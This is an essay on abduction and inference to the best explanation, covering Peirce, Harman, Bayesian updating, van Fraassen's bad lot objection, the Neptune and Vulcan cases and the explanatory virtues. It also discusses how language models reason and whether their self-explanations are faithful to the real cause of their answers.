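# Inference to the Best Explanation in Machine Reasoning and the Self-Explanation of AI Systems

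## What abduction is, and what it means for a system to explain itself

Abduction is reasoning from an observation to a hypothesis that would explain it. Physicians do it when they infer a disease from symptoms, and mechanics do it when they infer a worn bearing from a noise in the engine. The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce (1839–1914) coined the term, but since the 1960s philosophers have mostly discussed it as inference to the best explanation. Researchers in artificial intelligence have written programs that compute explanations, and they now test whether language models, the systems behind chatbots, can reason from evidence to its likely cause. People also ask these models to explain their own behaviour, as when a user asks a chatbot why it ranked one job applicant above another.

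### The kitchen table

Igor Douven's *Abduction* (2011), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives an everyday example. Someone walks into the kitchen one morning and finds a plate and a cup on the table, with breadcrumbs, butter, jam, sugar and an empty milk carton. She concludes that a housemate got up in the night for a snack and was too tired to clear the table. A burglar who stopped to eat, or a housemate who arranged the scene to fool her, would also explain what she sees, but she passes over these explanations because they seem contrived to her.

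Her premises could all be true and her conclusion false, because the premises are consistent with a burglar having eaten the jam. This cannot happen in a deduction. Anyone who accepts that all As are Bs and that this thing is an A, but denies that it is a B, has contradicted himself.

Nor does she have any statistics. Douven's example of a statistical induction starts from the premise that 96 per cent of Flemish college students speak both Dutch and French. Louise is a Flemish college student, so Louise speaks both. That inference needs only the frequency, and it would go through just as well for a person with no idea why so many Flemish students are bilingual. The woman in the kitchen has never counted mornings with crumbs. She believes in the snack because a snack would explain the table. (Abduction can still make use of frequencies. A person who has seen many gray elephants and no others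 may infer that all elephants are gray because that would best explain the run of sightings, and Douven counts this as abduction.)

Now suppose she notices that someone has forced the kitchen window. The snack is no longer the best explanation, even though everything she saw on the table is still there. Logicians call this kind of inference non-monotonic, meaning that an added premise can remove a conclusion that the earlier premises supported. This can't happen with a valid deduction, but it can with induction. *Wiring the 'Why'* (Salimi, Parnian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of abductive reasoning in language models, classes both induction and abduction as open to defeat by new information and as going beyond what the premises contain. Abduction differs from induction in its appeal to explanation.

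### From Peirce to Harman

Peirce set out the logical form of abduction in *Abduction and Perceptual Judgments* (1903). Nearly in his words, it runs:

> Someone observes a surprising fact, C.
> If A were true, C would be a matter of course.
> So there is reason to suspect that A is true.

In the kitchen, C is the state of the table and A is the midnight snack. The conclusion is very weak. It gives a reason to suspect A, and Peirce held that abduction asserts its conclusion "only problematically or conjecturally". A reasoner should then test the suspicion. In *Pragmatism*, the next part of the same text, Peirce argued that the whole purpose of an explanatory hypothesis is to be tested by experiment, and that a good one leads through experiment to expectations that events do not disappoint. The reasoner uses deduction to work out what else would be true if A were true, and then induction to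 judge A by how many of those consequences hold up.

The discovery of Neptune followed roughly this course. Astronomers in the early nineteenth century found that Uranus strayed from the orbit Newton's theory predicted. The theory might have been wrong, but John Couch Adams and Urbain Leverrier, working independently, proposed that an unseen eighth planet was disturbing the orbit, and astronomers soon found it.

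Peirce also claimed that abduction is the only logical operation that introduces a new idea, which fits badly with his own schema. As Douven recounts in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peirce on Abduction*, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt pointed out in 1958 that the hypothesis A already appears in the schema's second line. Anyone who uses the schema must already have thought of A, so it cannot describe how people come to think of A. Peirce had partly conceded the point. He wrote that nobody can conjecture A until its whole content is present in the premise, and he traced the raw material of inference to mental activity that the reasoner does not control, since deliberate reasoning has to start somewhere. This leaves the production of hypotheses outside the logic that was supposed to cover it. Frankfurt also tried reading the schema as a filter on ideas one already has, but rejected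 that reading because infinitely many hypotheses might account for any given fact. Douven is less sure that this second objection works, since far fewer hypotheses would explain the fact satisfactorily.

The modern formulation comes from Gilbert Harman (1965), in *La inferencia a la mejor explicación*, the Spanish edition of a paper he first published in *The Philosophical Review*. In the English text, reproduced in the textbook *Inferring and Explaining*, a reasoner infers that a hypothesis is true from the premise that it "would provide a 'better' explanation for the evidence than would any other hypothesis". This conclusion is stronger than Peirce's, which is only that the hypothesis is worth testing. Harman therefore adds a requirement missing from Peirce's schema, that the reasoner be in a position to reject the rival hypotheses. A detective who decides that the butler did it, for example,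 is judging that no other account of all the facts is plausible or simple enough to accept. Harman listed simplicity, plausibility, how much a hypothesis explains and how little of it is ad hoc as marks of a better hypothesis, but declined to elaborate on them. Philosophers have since debated both the list and the exact wording of the rule.

Harman also thought that ordinary induction was a special case of inference to the best explanation. On his view, going from "all observed As are Bs" to "all As are Bs" is reasonable only when the general claim explains the observations better than alternatives such as a rigged sample. If he is right, the kitchen example and the Flemish students example differ less than they seem to. Philosophers still disagree about this, but little of what follows depends on who is right.

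Peirce and Harman are more usefully read as describing different parts of one process than as disagreeing over the meaning of a word. The philosopher Peter Lipton came to present it this way: the reasoner first produces a limited set of candidate explanations, then accepts the best of them. Salimi and colleagues adopt this division for language models. Given an observation O, hypothesis generation yields a set of candidates {h₁, h₂, …, hₙ}, some recalled from familiar cases and some perhaps new. Hypothesis selection then picks the best candidate, h*. "Abduction" here covers both stages, and "inference to the best explanation" means the second.

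The stages fail in different ways. The woman in the kitchen might think of the burglar but dismiss him too quickly, which is a failure of selection. If she never thinks of the burglar, she won't reach the truth however carefully she compares the snack with the prank. A test in which a language model picks the better of two given explanations therefore measures much less than one in which it must come up with its own.

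### Bayes' rule

Probability theory offers a way to put numbers on the selection stage. It starts from conditional probability, the probability of one statement on the supposition that another is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* has the standard definition, here for a hypothesis H and evidence E:

P(H | E) = P(H and E) / P(E)

The top of the fraction equals P(E | H) × P(H). Substituting that gives Bayes' rule, after the English cleric Thomas Bayes, whose essay on the subject appeared posthumously in 1764:

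P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

In words, the probability of a hypothesis given some evidence is its probability beforehand, multiplied by how probable the hypothesis makes the evidence, and divided by how probable the evidence was overall. P(H) is the prior probability, or prior. P(H | E) is the posterior, which a Bayesian reasoner adopts as her new probability for H if she becomes certain of E and learns nothing else. P(E | H) is the likelihood, a term that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* calls an unfortunate choice. The term can mislead because the likelihood of a hypothesis is a probability of the evidence. The hypothesis that jam-eating burglars broke in, for example, would make the crumbs very probable but is itself improbable.

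The denominator P(E) is the sum of P(E | Hᵢ) × P(Hᵢ) over a list of hypotheses that exclude one another and between them cover every possibility. Nobody has such a list for a kitchen table. To compare just two hypotheses, though, one can divide one posterior by the other, and P(E) drops out:

P(H₁ | E) / P(H₂ | E) = [P(E | H₁) / P(E | H₂)] × [P(H₁) / P(H₂)]

Suppose, to use invented figures, that a housemate has a midnight snack one night in ten and a burglar breaks in one night in 2,000. A snack leaves this sort of mess one time in five, and a burglary one time in fifty. The likelihoods favour the snack by 10 to 1 and the priors favour it by 200 to 1, so after seeing the table the woman should favour the snack by 2,000 to 1. Then she sees the forced window. Burglars force a window half the time, while the chance of finding one forced on a night with a snack and no burglar is 1 in 10,000,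 which gives a ratio of 5,000 to 1 for the burglar. If the window and the mess are independent of each other under each hypothesis, she can multiply again, and she ends up favouring the burglar by 5 to 2. The burglar is now the best explanation, and she needed no special rule for withdrawing her earlier conclusion.

Priors vary with circumstances in a way that likelihoods may not. *Inference to the Best Explanation*, on the website The Information Philosopher, gives the example of wet grass. Rain is a good explanation in New England but a poor one in Arizona at the height of the dry season, where a sprinkler is more likely. A dry street beside the wet lawn counts against rain in both places. The arithmetic is also limited to the explanations being compared, so a ratio of 5 to 2 between snack and burglar contains no information about the prank, or about any explanation that nobody thought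 to include.

### Inside a language model

A language model is a neural network, a large mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. It takes text as input and outputs a probability for each possible next token (a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark). To produce a reply, software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the network on the extended text, repeating these steps until the reply is complete.

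The network first turns each token into a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers. It then passes these vectors through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each layer computes new vectors, called activations, from those of the layer below, mixing in information from earlier tokens. Activations differ with every input, while the weights normally stay the same throughout a conversation. If a model has anything worth calling an internal state, the activations are the obvious place to look for it.

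Developers set the weights by training, in which an algorithm repeatedly adjusts them so that the network gives a higher probability to the token that actually comes next in the training text. Fine-tuning is further training on a narrower set of examples. Salimi and colleagues say that most attempts to train models for abduction use fine-tuning on examples that people have annotated with premises, observations and hypotheses. Prompting is an alternative that takes fewer resources and changes only the instructions in the input, not the weights.

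Many models now write out reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they give an answer. Each new token depends on the tokens before it, so this text can affect the answer, which is one reason models often do better on hard problems when they produce it. But the text may not affect the answer in every case, and it may leave out other things that did. A chain of thought is itself output, produced by computation in the model's activations.

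Researchers have two basic tools for getting at that computation. A probe is a small classifier that reads activations. To build one, a researcher might run a model on several thousand sentences, half of them true and half false, record the activation **a** at one layer for each sentence, and fit a weight vector **w** and a number b so that

p = σ(**w** · **a** + b)

comes out near 1 for the true sentences and near 0 for the false ones. (The function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1.) If the probe also works on sentences that played no part in fitting it, that layer carries information that separates the true sentences from the false. The model may still make no use of that information. The probe may also have latched on to something that merely goes along with truth in those sentences, such as their length.

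An intervention tests whether a model uses an activation to produce its answer. The researcher changes the activation while the model is running and observes the effect on the output. One method overwrites the activation with one recorded from a different input. Another adds a chosen vector **v** at strength α, so that **a** becomes **a** + α**v**. If the answer shifts as predicted, and comparable changes elsewhere in the model do not affect it, then the activation helped cause the answer. This is much better evidence than a probe can give, but too strong an intervention can put the model in a state that never arises in normal operation, and its behavior in that state may reveal little about how it normally works.

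### The reasoner's own behaviour

One of Harman's examples concerns other people's minds. A man touches a hot stove and jerks his hand away, and an onlooker infers that the hand hurts, because pain would best explain the movement. Harman then considers a case in which the hand does hurt, but something else made the man pull it back. The onlooker's belief is true, but she doesn't know that the hand hurts, because she inferred it from a false explanation of the movement.

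The man at the stove does not seem to need any of this. He says his hand hurts, and most people would suppose he says so because of the pain, not because he watched his arm move. It is less obvious what he is doing when he explains why he took one job over another. He may be reporting something only he has access to. Or he may be doing what the onlooker does, but observing himself, and working out which motive would best account for his choice.

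The same doubt applies to a language model's self-explanation, its own statement of why it produced an output or what state it is in. Suppose the chatbot that ranked the job applicants gives experience as its reason. That statement might depend on the activations that produced the ranking, or it might come from training text about how recruiters usually justify such choices, in which case an outsider who had seen the same applications could have written it. The wording could be identical in both cases, and the statement could be true in both, just as the onlooker can be right about the pain. A self-explanation can therefore be faithful, meaning that it matches the real cause of the answer, without being grounded, meaning that this cause also produced the explanation. A researcher can change the suspected cause inside a language model, which isn't possible with the man at the stove.

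That leaves open how people and machines carry out abduction, when the result is reliable, and what follows when a reasoner explains its own behaviour.

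## When it is reasonable to infer the best explanation

The woman in the kitchen believed the best explanation she could think of. Whether she was right to do so depends partly on how much she concluded from its being the best. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Douven sets out three rules she might have been following, each of which starts from evidence E and a list of candidate explanations.

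- The plain rule: infer that the candidate that best explains E is true.
- The threshold rule: infer that this candidate is true, provided it is also a good enough explanation.
- The comparative rule: infer only that this candidate is closer to the truth than the others on the list.

Textbooks usually present the rule as inferring that the best explanation is true. Many philosophers find this too strong and would infer only that the explanation is probably or approximately true. That change does little to answer the main objection to the rule.

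### The bad lot

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen pressed this objection in *Laws and Symmetry* (1989). His argument runs as follows:

1. A reasoner can rank only the explanations that somebody has thought of.
2. Under the plain rule, she concludes from this ranking that the top explanation is true.
3. She will usually be right only if the true explanation is usually on her list.
4. The ranking gives her no reason to think that it is. She would need grounds for believing that people tend to hit on the truth when they think up explanations.
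5. She has no such grounds.
6. So she has no reason to trust the plain rule.

If the true explanation is missing from a reasoner's list, she ends up with what van Fraassen called "the best of a bad lot". If her lists contain the true explanation 30 per cent of the time, she will be right only 30 per cent of the time even if she ranks the candidates perfectly. Concluding only that the best explanation is probably true doesn't solve the problem, because a hypothesis can be better than two implausible alternatives and still be improbable.

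The controversial claim is that she has no grounds for thinking the truth is on her list. The mere possibility of a missing hypothesis would be weak support for this, since any non-deductive inference can fail. But *Abductive Reasoning in Science* (Dellsén, 2024) cites historical work suggesting that scientists are sometimes in this position. In the nineteenth century, Charles Darwin, Francis Galton and August Weismann each proposed a false theory of heredity. Theodor Boveri and Walter Sutton did not propose the chromosome theory until the early twentieth century, so nobody comparing the earlier theories could have chosen it.

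### Neptune and Vulcan

Leverrier, who helped predict Neptune from the irregular motion of Uranus, later used the same reasoning and failed. He had found that Mercury's perihelion, the point of its orbit nearest the Sun, was moving forward slightly faster than Newton's theory predicted. In 1859 he proposed that the cause was an unseen planet or group of smaller bodies between Mercury and the Sun. Astronomers called the planet Vulcan and searched for it for decades. Several observers reported seeing it, but none of the sightings was confirmed.

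Albert Einstein explained the drift in November 1915 with his new general theory of relativity. He put the discrepancy at about 45 arcseconds a century (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). He stressed that his theory accounted for it "without having to posit any special hypothesis at all", in a passage quoted in John Norton's *Inference to the Best Explanation: The General Account* (2018).

Leverrier's case for Vulcan was about as good as his case for Neptune had been, and arguably better, since he could now cite his success with Neptune. But an unseen planet was disturbing Uranus, so the true explanation had been among the candidates. For Mercury, astronomers could consider unseen matter, faulty observations or some adjustment to Newton's law, but not general relativity, which nobody had conceived.

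A theory incurs what Norton calls "evidential debt" when it needs an extra posit that has no evidence of its own. Neptune and Vulcan both began as posits of this kind. Astronomers soon settled the debt for Neptune by finding it, but they never found Vulcan. Norton also separates two steps that the plain rule combines. Scientists first show that one theory does better than its rivals, which he thinks they can often do on solid grounds. They then suppose that this theory is the best possible one and good enough to accept. This second step commonly rests on the presumption that nobody could come up with a better theory, which is hard to justify and often unstated.

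### Adding candidates or concluding less

The quickest repair is to add "none of the above" to the list of candidates H₁ to Hₙ, meaning that all of them are false. The list then covers every possibility, so something on it must be true. Lipton made a similar proposal in 1993. But "none of the above" doesn't explain anything in particular. Astronomers in 1859 could have added it to their explanations of Mercury's drift, and it might well have been true. Since it made no prediction about Mercury's orbit, it would have come last in any ranking, and the plain rule would still have led them to Vulcan.

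Lipton had a more ambitious reply, which Dellsén sets out. To rank explanations reliably, scientists need background theories that are mostly true. They got those theories by earlier inferences to the best explanation, so the true explanation must often have been among those they considered. If that is right, van Fraassen can't grant that scientists are good at ranking explanations while denying that they are good at thinking them up.

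Dellsén answers that scientists can rank theories well in a weaker sense. They can be reliable relative to their background theories, just as a logician who argues validly from false premises is reliable relative to those premises. His example is Alfred Wegener's theory of continental drift. Geologists in the early twentieth century ranked it below the theory that continents stay put, partly because the geophysics of the day ruled out such rapid movement. They ranked competently from mistaken premises. The astronomers who preferred Vulcan also ranked well in that sense, so I don't think Lipton's reply succeeds.

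Other philosophers, including Stathis Psillos, argue that background knowledge narrows the possible explanations to a few serious candidates before anyone ranks them. Frank Cabrera (2023), in *Inference to the Best Explanation – An Overview*, defends this reply but admits that background knowledge can mislead. Most physicists resisted Einstein's 1905 proposal that light comes in particles for about twenty years, because it conflicted with the well-supported wave theory. Cabrera answers that hopelessly wrong background beliefs would ruin any non-deductive method, so they are no special objection to this one. He credits Jonah Schupbach (2014) with exploring a similar argument in more depth. This is a fair reply to a critic who doubts everything at once, but the background beliefs behind the search for Vulcan were far from hopeless. Newton's theory worked almost everywhere, and astronomers had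 no obvious way of telling that Mercury was an exception.

The threshold rule is a more direct response. Alan Musgrave required the winning explanation to be satisfactory, and Lipton required it to be good enough. Either condition allows a reasoner to accept none of a poor set of candidates. However, nobody has yet given a criterion for how good is good enough, and Dellsén doubts that a fixed standard would solve the problem. Scientists who accepted theories that were later overturned presumably thought they were good enough at the time. Vulcan would probably have met any standard that Neptune met, since it was the same kind of explanation for the same kind of anomaly.

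Theo Kuipers, who proposed the comparative rule, avoids the bad lot problem by weakening the conclusion. When one hypothesis explains the evidence better than its rivals, the reasoner infers only that it is closer to the truth than they are, so she needs no assumption about hypotheses she has missed. This conclusion is often too weak to act on. Dellsén's example is climate policy, which governments base on the conviction that human activity is almost certainly warming the planet, not just on the judgment that this theory is better than its current rivals. The comparison can also be wrong. In 1859 an unseen planet looked like a better explanation of Mercury's orbit than a change to Newton's law of gravitation, but the change was arguably closer to the truth.

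Dellsén's own proposal is to conclude, for most purposes, only that one hypothesis is likelier than its available rivals, which is enough to make it a working hypothesis. For outright acceptance, he requires what he calls explanatory consolidation. Over time, evidence for the hypothesis accumulates, making it less plausible that anything else could explain all of it equally well, and people try and fail to devise a better explanation. Both developments provide information about whether the available hypotheses leave out one that is as good or better, which the original ranking did not provide.

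This would have handled Vulcan correctly, since the searches never produced the evidence that consolidation requires. Newton's theory of gravitation is a harder case, because by 1859 it had well over a century of supporting evidence and no successful rival. One can reply that the theory was approximately true, and for the motions of planets it was, but that is harder to defend for what the theory implied about the nature of gravity and space.

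The form of inference to the best explanation that survives these arguments is fairly close to Peirce's view. A reasoner has good reason to test the hypothesis she ranks first. To believe it, she also needs some evidence that her list of hypotheses was a good one, which she may get from successful tests or a serious search for rivals.

### Conflict with Bayes' rule

Van Fraassen also argued against the weaker view that good explanations deserve more probability but not outright belief. Bayes' rule contains no term for explanation. A rule that rewards explanation is redundant if it always agrees with Bayes' rule, and van Fraassen argued that it is irrational if it sometimes disagrees.

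He had a related objection to treating good explanation as a sign of truth. He claimed that a better explanation has to be more informative, and that a more informative theory can't be more probable because it has more ways of being false. That holds when one theory is the other with something added. "A housemate had a snack, and it was strawberry jam" can't be more probable than "a housemate had a snack". But most rival theories aren't related like this. The burglar story is not the snack story plus an extra claim, so the objection doesn't settle which of them is more probable.

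Douven's response to the dilemma was to defend a rule that openly disagrees with Bayes. For hypotheses that exclude one another and cover every possibility, the rule that Dellsén gives in slightly simplified form is:

P′(Hᵢ) = [P(E | Hᵢ) × P(Hᵢ) + f(Hᵢ)] / Σⱼ [P(E | Hⱼ) × P(Hⱼ) + f(Hⱼ)]

P′ is the new probability, after learning E. The bonus f equals some positive number b for the hypothesis that best explains E and zero for all the others. The sum in the denominator runs over every hypothesis and makes the new probabilities add up to 1, so any probability the best explanation gains from the bonus is taken from the others. If b is set to zero, the formula is Bayes' rule.

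Suppose hypotheses H₁ and H₂ each have a prior probability of 0.5, and H₁ gives the evidence a probability of 0.4 while H₂ gives it 0.2. Multiplying these by the priors gives 0.20 and 0.10, so by Bayes' rule the new probability of H₁ is 0.20/0.30, or 0.667. Adding a bonus of 0.05 to H₁'s product because it is the better explanation raises its new probability to 0.25/0.35, or 0.714.

The effect grows with repetition. Suppose the same kind of evidence turns up twice more, each time independently, and H₁ remains the better explanation. After three observations, the Bayesian assigns H₁ a probability of 0.889 and Douven's reasoner assigns it 0.931. She becomes confident in H₁ sooner than the Bayesian, which is an advantage if H₁ is true but a larger error if the observations were a fluke and H₂ is true.

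### The Dutch book

A Dutch book is a set of bets that someone considers individually fair but that together guarantee her a loss. Van Fraassen used an argument by the philosopher David Lewis, which shows that a bookmaker can construct a Dutch book against anyone who plans to depart from Bayes' rule and will take any bet she considers fair. Philosophers call it a dynamic Dutch book because the bets come at different times.

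The figures above are enough to build one. Before the evidence comes in, the reasoner gives E a probability of 0.3, and gives H₁ a probability of 2/3 on the supposition that E is true. She plans to raise H₁ to 5/7 if she learns E. The bookmaker makes two deals with her now:

- She sells him a ticket for $14 that pays him $21 if H₁ is true. If E turns out to be false, they cancel the sale. Since 2/3 of $21 is $14, she thinks this fair.
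- She pays him 30 cents for a ticket that pays her $1 if E is true. At a probability of 0.3, this is also fair.

If E is false, they cancel the first deal and she loses her 30 cents. If E is true, she wins 70 cents on the second deal. But she now gives H₁ a probability of 5/7, so she will pay $15 for a ticket just like the one she sold for $14. The payouts on the two tickets offset each other, so she loses $1 on them and 30 cents overall. She could have worked out before betting that she would lose 30 cents either way.

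Patrick Maher (1992) and Brian Skyrms (1993) replied that a loss in one respect may be worth accepting for a gain in another. A rule that leaves someone open to losing money on an unusual series of bets might still be worth using if it found the truth faster. Douven (1999) added that rules for changing beliefs lead to losses only in combination with rules for acting on those beliefs, so coherence is a property of the combination. A reasoner who looks ahead can refuse to buy back the ticket for $15. I find this less persuasive than Maher and Skyrms's reply, because she would be refusing a bet that is fair by her own probabilities.

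### What the simulations measured

The reply about costs and benefits works only if the bonus rule has a benefit. Douven looked for one in computer simulations, which he published in 2013 and developed in *The Art of Abduction* (2022). Simulated agents tossed a coin of unknown bias and divided their probability among eleven hypotheses, from 0 per cent heads to 100 per cent in steps of ten. Some used Bayes' rule and others used the bonus rule. Douven recorded how soon each agent gave the true hypothesis a probability above a high threshold such as 0.9.

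As Dellsén reports, the agents with the bonus tended to reach the threshold much faster. They also gave high probabilities to false hypotheses more often. Speed alone is not impressive, because any agent can reach a threshold sooner by jumping to conclusions.

Douven also scored each agent's accuracy by the squared difference between the probability it gave each hypothesis and the hypothesis's truth value (1 if true, 0 if false). The bonus agents were usually more accurate than the Bayesians, but only slightly. When the Bayesians were more accurate, the gap was much larger.

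The worked example has the same pattern. Given the evidence, and taking the priors and likelihoods at face value, H₁ is true two times in three:

| Squared error for H₁ | Bayes' rule | Bonus rule |
|---|---|---|
| When H₁ is true | 0.111 | 0.082 |
| When H₁ is false | 0.444 | 0.510 |
| Average | 0.222 | 0.224 |

So the bonus rule does better in two cases out of three but slightly worse on average. The lower average does not depend on the figures chosen here. Hilary Greaves and David Wallace proved in 2006 that, for a wide class of accuracy measures, a reasoner judging by her own prior will always expect Bayes' rule to give the best results. She could still prefer to be closer to the truth most of the time, even if she is occasionally further away. That preference might suit a researcher racing to publish, but it would be strange in a doctor whose rare large errors kill people.

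The bonus rule may do better in groups. Douven and Wenmackers (2017), in *Inference to the Best Explanation versus Bayes's Rule in a Social Setting*, simulated agents who gathered evidence and also averaged their probabilities with those of agents who held similar views. The bonus rule outperformed Bayes' rule in these simulations. But averaging is not a Bayesian step, so the "Bayesians" were following Bayes' rule only part of the time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites two later papers with findings similar to Douven's results on speed. Trpin and Pellert (2019) studied uncertain evidence, and De Pretis, Glielmo and Landes (2025) studied the estimation of economic models.

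It is unclear how far any of this supports inference to the best explanation. In the coin simulations, the "best explainer" was the hypothesis nearest to the observed frequency, so after 681 heads in 1,000 tosses, the hypothesis of a 70 per cent bias received the bonus. Simplicity and scope played no part. Dellsén adds that these agents could correct an overconfident mistake by tossing the coin again, whereas scientists may need a new experiment or months of fieldwork to get new evidence. The simulations do show that Bayes' rule isn't best by every reasonable measure, a more modest claim that is close to Douven's own.

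### Explanation inside Bayes' rule

Most philosophers who want to keep both Bayesian reasoning and inference to the best explanation have avoided giving the best explanation a bonus in probability beyond what Bayes' rule allows. Lipton thought that explanatory considerations should help to set the priors and likelihoods, which Bayes' rule doesn't supply, and that we should then update by the rule. Douven objects that a neighbour might already give the best explanations high priors for no reason. On the standard Bayesian view the neighbour is doing nothing wrong, and it isn't clear what he should change to take Lipton's advice.

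Jonathan Weisberg (2009) tried to say more about where the priors come from. He began with the principle of indifference, under which a reasoner with no reason to favour any hypothesis gives them all the same prior. These priors depend on how she divides up the possibilities. The burglar gets one half if the options are "housemate or burglar", but one third if she counts two housemates separately. Weisberg suggested that explanatory considerations favour some divisions over others, and that she could average over the ones that remain, giving more weight to those with more explanatory merit. He admitted that the proposal was incomplete. It doesn't specify how to choose the weights, and she may have overlooked the best way of dividing up the possibilities, which is another form of the bad lot problem.

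Henderson (2014) argues in *Bayesianism and Inference to the Best Explanation* that the two approaches already depend on much the same considerations. On her view, better explanations need less fine-tuning. Suppose one theory predicts an observation outright, while another has an adjustable quantity with ten equally probable settings, only one of which predicts that observation. The likelihoods are 1 and 0.1, so Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of the first theory over the second by ten, with no added preference for good explanations.

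On the heuristic view, inference to the best explanation is a practical way to approximate Bayes' rule. Samir Okasha's example is a doctor deciding whether an injured child has pulled a muscle or torn a ligament. She reasons that young children often tear ligaments but rarely pull muscles, and that the symptoms are just what a torn ligament would produce. She has compared the priors and then the likelihoods without calculating anything.

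A modest Bayesian might object that we should not use these probabilities where nobody can estimate them with any confidence. Dellsén defends the heuristic view but limits it to comparisons. To say how probable the ligament hypothesis is, the doctor would need the overall probability of the symptoms, which depends on every possible explanation, including those nobody has thought of. Her reasoning supports examining the ligament first but does not by itself support much confidence that it is torn.

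### Does explaining add any evidence?

William Roche and Elliott Sober argued in 2013 that explanation adds no evidence at all. Let X be the fact that a hypothesis H would, if true, explain the evidence E. If explaining mattered as evidence, they reasoned, learning X should raise the probability of H beyond what E had already done. They held that it doesn't:

P(H | E and X) = P(H | E)

In statistical terms, E screens off X from H. In the kitchen example, the calculation already included how often a snack leaves crumbs and an empty milk carton. Raising the probability of a snack further because it would explain the crumbs would count the same consideration twice.

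Kevin McCain and Ted Poston replied in 2014 that a fact can matter without changing the probability. It may affect the probability's resilience, meaning how little new evidence changes it. For example, two people might each give a coin a 0.5 chance of landing heads on the next toss. One knows nothing about the coin, while the other has examined it closely and understands why it should be fair. Ten heads in a row should change the first person's estimate much more than the second's. Understanding why something happens can likewise make a belief more resilient.

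This reply seems right about resilience, but it doesn't refute Roche and Sober's equation. (Nevin Climenhaga disputes the equation itself, including in Roche and Sober's own example.) The equation counts directly against adding a bonus for explanatory quality after the likelihoods have been taken into account. It counts much less against Lipton, as Dellsén notes, because Lipton's reasoner uses explanatory considerations to arrive at P(H | E). Those considerations can therefore help determine that probability even if they wouldn't change it afterward.

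### Is abduction reliable?

Richard Boyd gave the best-known argument for the reliability of abduction in the 1980s. Scientists rely on accepted theories to design experiments, decide which disturbances to shield them from, and choose between hypotheses. These methods keep producing theories that predict well. Boyd argued that the best explanation for this success is that the accepted theories are at least approximately true. Since scientists reached most of those theories by abduction, he concluded that abduction is reliable.

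Larry Laudan and Arthur Fine objected that Boyd's argument is circular. Boyd infers that the theories are approximately true because this would best explain their success, which is the kind of inference in dispute. The bad lot objection also applies to his argument, since there may be other explanations of the success. Van Fraassen had offered one such explanation in 1980, that surviving theories predict well because scientists discard those that predict badly.

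Psillos defended Boyd by distinguishing two kinds of circularity. An argument is premise-circular if its conclusion is among its premises, and such an argument is always worthless. An argument is rule-circular if it uses an inference rule to reach a conclusion about that same rule. Psillos thought this could be acceptable so long as using the rule doesn't guarantee a favourable conclusion about it. He claimed that Boyd's argument meets this condition because the best explanation of scientific success could have been something other than the truth of scientific theories.

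The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy tests this defence with an imaginary community that always infers the worst explanation. Its theories constantly fail, and its members conclude that their method is reliable, because that is the worst explanation of the failures. Their argument is rule-circular in the same way as Boyd's. Psillos can exclude it because he also requires that one have no reason to doubt the rule, and these people have plenty. But abduction has led people to false conclusions too, and he doesn't say how many such failures would amount to a reason for doubt. He thought Boyd's argument could reassure people who already trust abduction, but he didn't expect it to convert anyone who rejects abduction.

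Rom Harré, Alexander Bird, Philip Kitcher and Douven have suggested a simpler route, counting cases. Each success of abduction, such as Neptune, gives some support to the claim that abduction is reliable, much as each black raven does for the claim that all ravens are black. Someone who distrusts abduction could accept this argument, because it is an ordinary induction. The count would also have to include failures, such as Vulcan and the three theories of heredity. The result might vary by field, because people are better at listing the possible causes of some things than of others.

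## What makes one explanation better than another

Someone who has listed every possible cause of an observation must still rank them. Harman named a few criteria for a better explanation but didn't define them. Philosophers now call such criteria explanatory virtues, and most think the best explanation is the one that does best on them overall.

### The virtues

Lists vary, but Dellsén's list and the one in Lipton's *Inference to the Best Explanation* (2000) include these between them:

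- Simplicity: the hypothesis posits few new things, or few new kinds of thing.
- Scope: it explains many different phenomena.
- Unification: it connects phenomena that had seemed unrelated.
- Mechanism: it gives information about how the cause produces the effect.
- Fit with background knowledge: it agrees with what the reasoner already takes herself to know.
- Not being ad hoc: it contains no assumption that someone added only to accommodate the evidence.

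Scope and unification are easy to confuse. Darwin's theory has scope because it explains both why species differ on either side of an ocean and why a human hand resembles a bat's wing. It unifies these facts by tracing both to descent from common ancestors. Two separate theories, one for each fact, could together explain as much without unifying them.

Lipton also counts precision as an explanatory virtue. Roche and Sober (2022), in *Purely Probabilistic Measures of Explanatory Power*, use the example of a trial which finds that giving up fried food reduces heart disease by 10 per cent. One model predicted a reduction of 9 to 11 per cent, and another predicted 2 to 20 per cent. They judge that the first model explains the result more powerfully.

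Some qualities on longer lists of explanatory virtues have little to do with truth. Testability, for example, makes a theory easier to check but no more likely to be true. Dellsén calls such qualities pragmatic virtues. An epistemic virtue, by contrast, is some indication that the hypothesis is true. "Simplicity" can refer to either kind. A theory that takes few words to state is convenient to use, while a theory that posits few things may, on some views, be more probable for that reason.

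The virtues can also conflict. Suppose the woman in the kitchen finds the crumbs and then notices that the front door is unlocked. A burglar would explain both, and so would two housemates, one who had a snack and one who forgot to lock up. The burglar is the simpler explanation because it involves one person instead of two, but the housemates fit better with what she knows about the house. If someone forgets to lock the door one night in twenty, regardless of who is eating, then the earlier invented figures for snacks and burglars make the housemates 100 times as probable as the burglar, even if burglars always leave the door unlocked.

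Scientists comparing theories seldom have figures like these, so they have to weigh the virtues against each other some other way. Samir Okasha argued in 2011 that they must estimate how much simpler one theory is and how much more the other explains, not just which is simpler and which has more scope. Such estimates are hard to make when philosophers still disagree about what simplicity and unification are.

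### The likeliest and the loveliest

The "best" explanation could mean the most probable one or the one that would provide the most understanding if it were true. Lipton calls these the likeliest and the loveliest explanations. He gives the example of explaining that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormative power", which is very likely to be true but tells us almost nothing about why opium works.

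The theory that scientists infer the likeliest explanation has much the same defect. It is true, but a theory of inference should also explain how scientists judge which hypothesis is most probable. Lipton compares it to saying that great chefs prepare the tastiest meals. So he proposes that scientists judge how likely a hypothesis is by its loveliness, meaning how much understanding it would provide. This claim is substantive and could turn out to be false.

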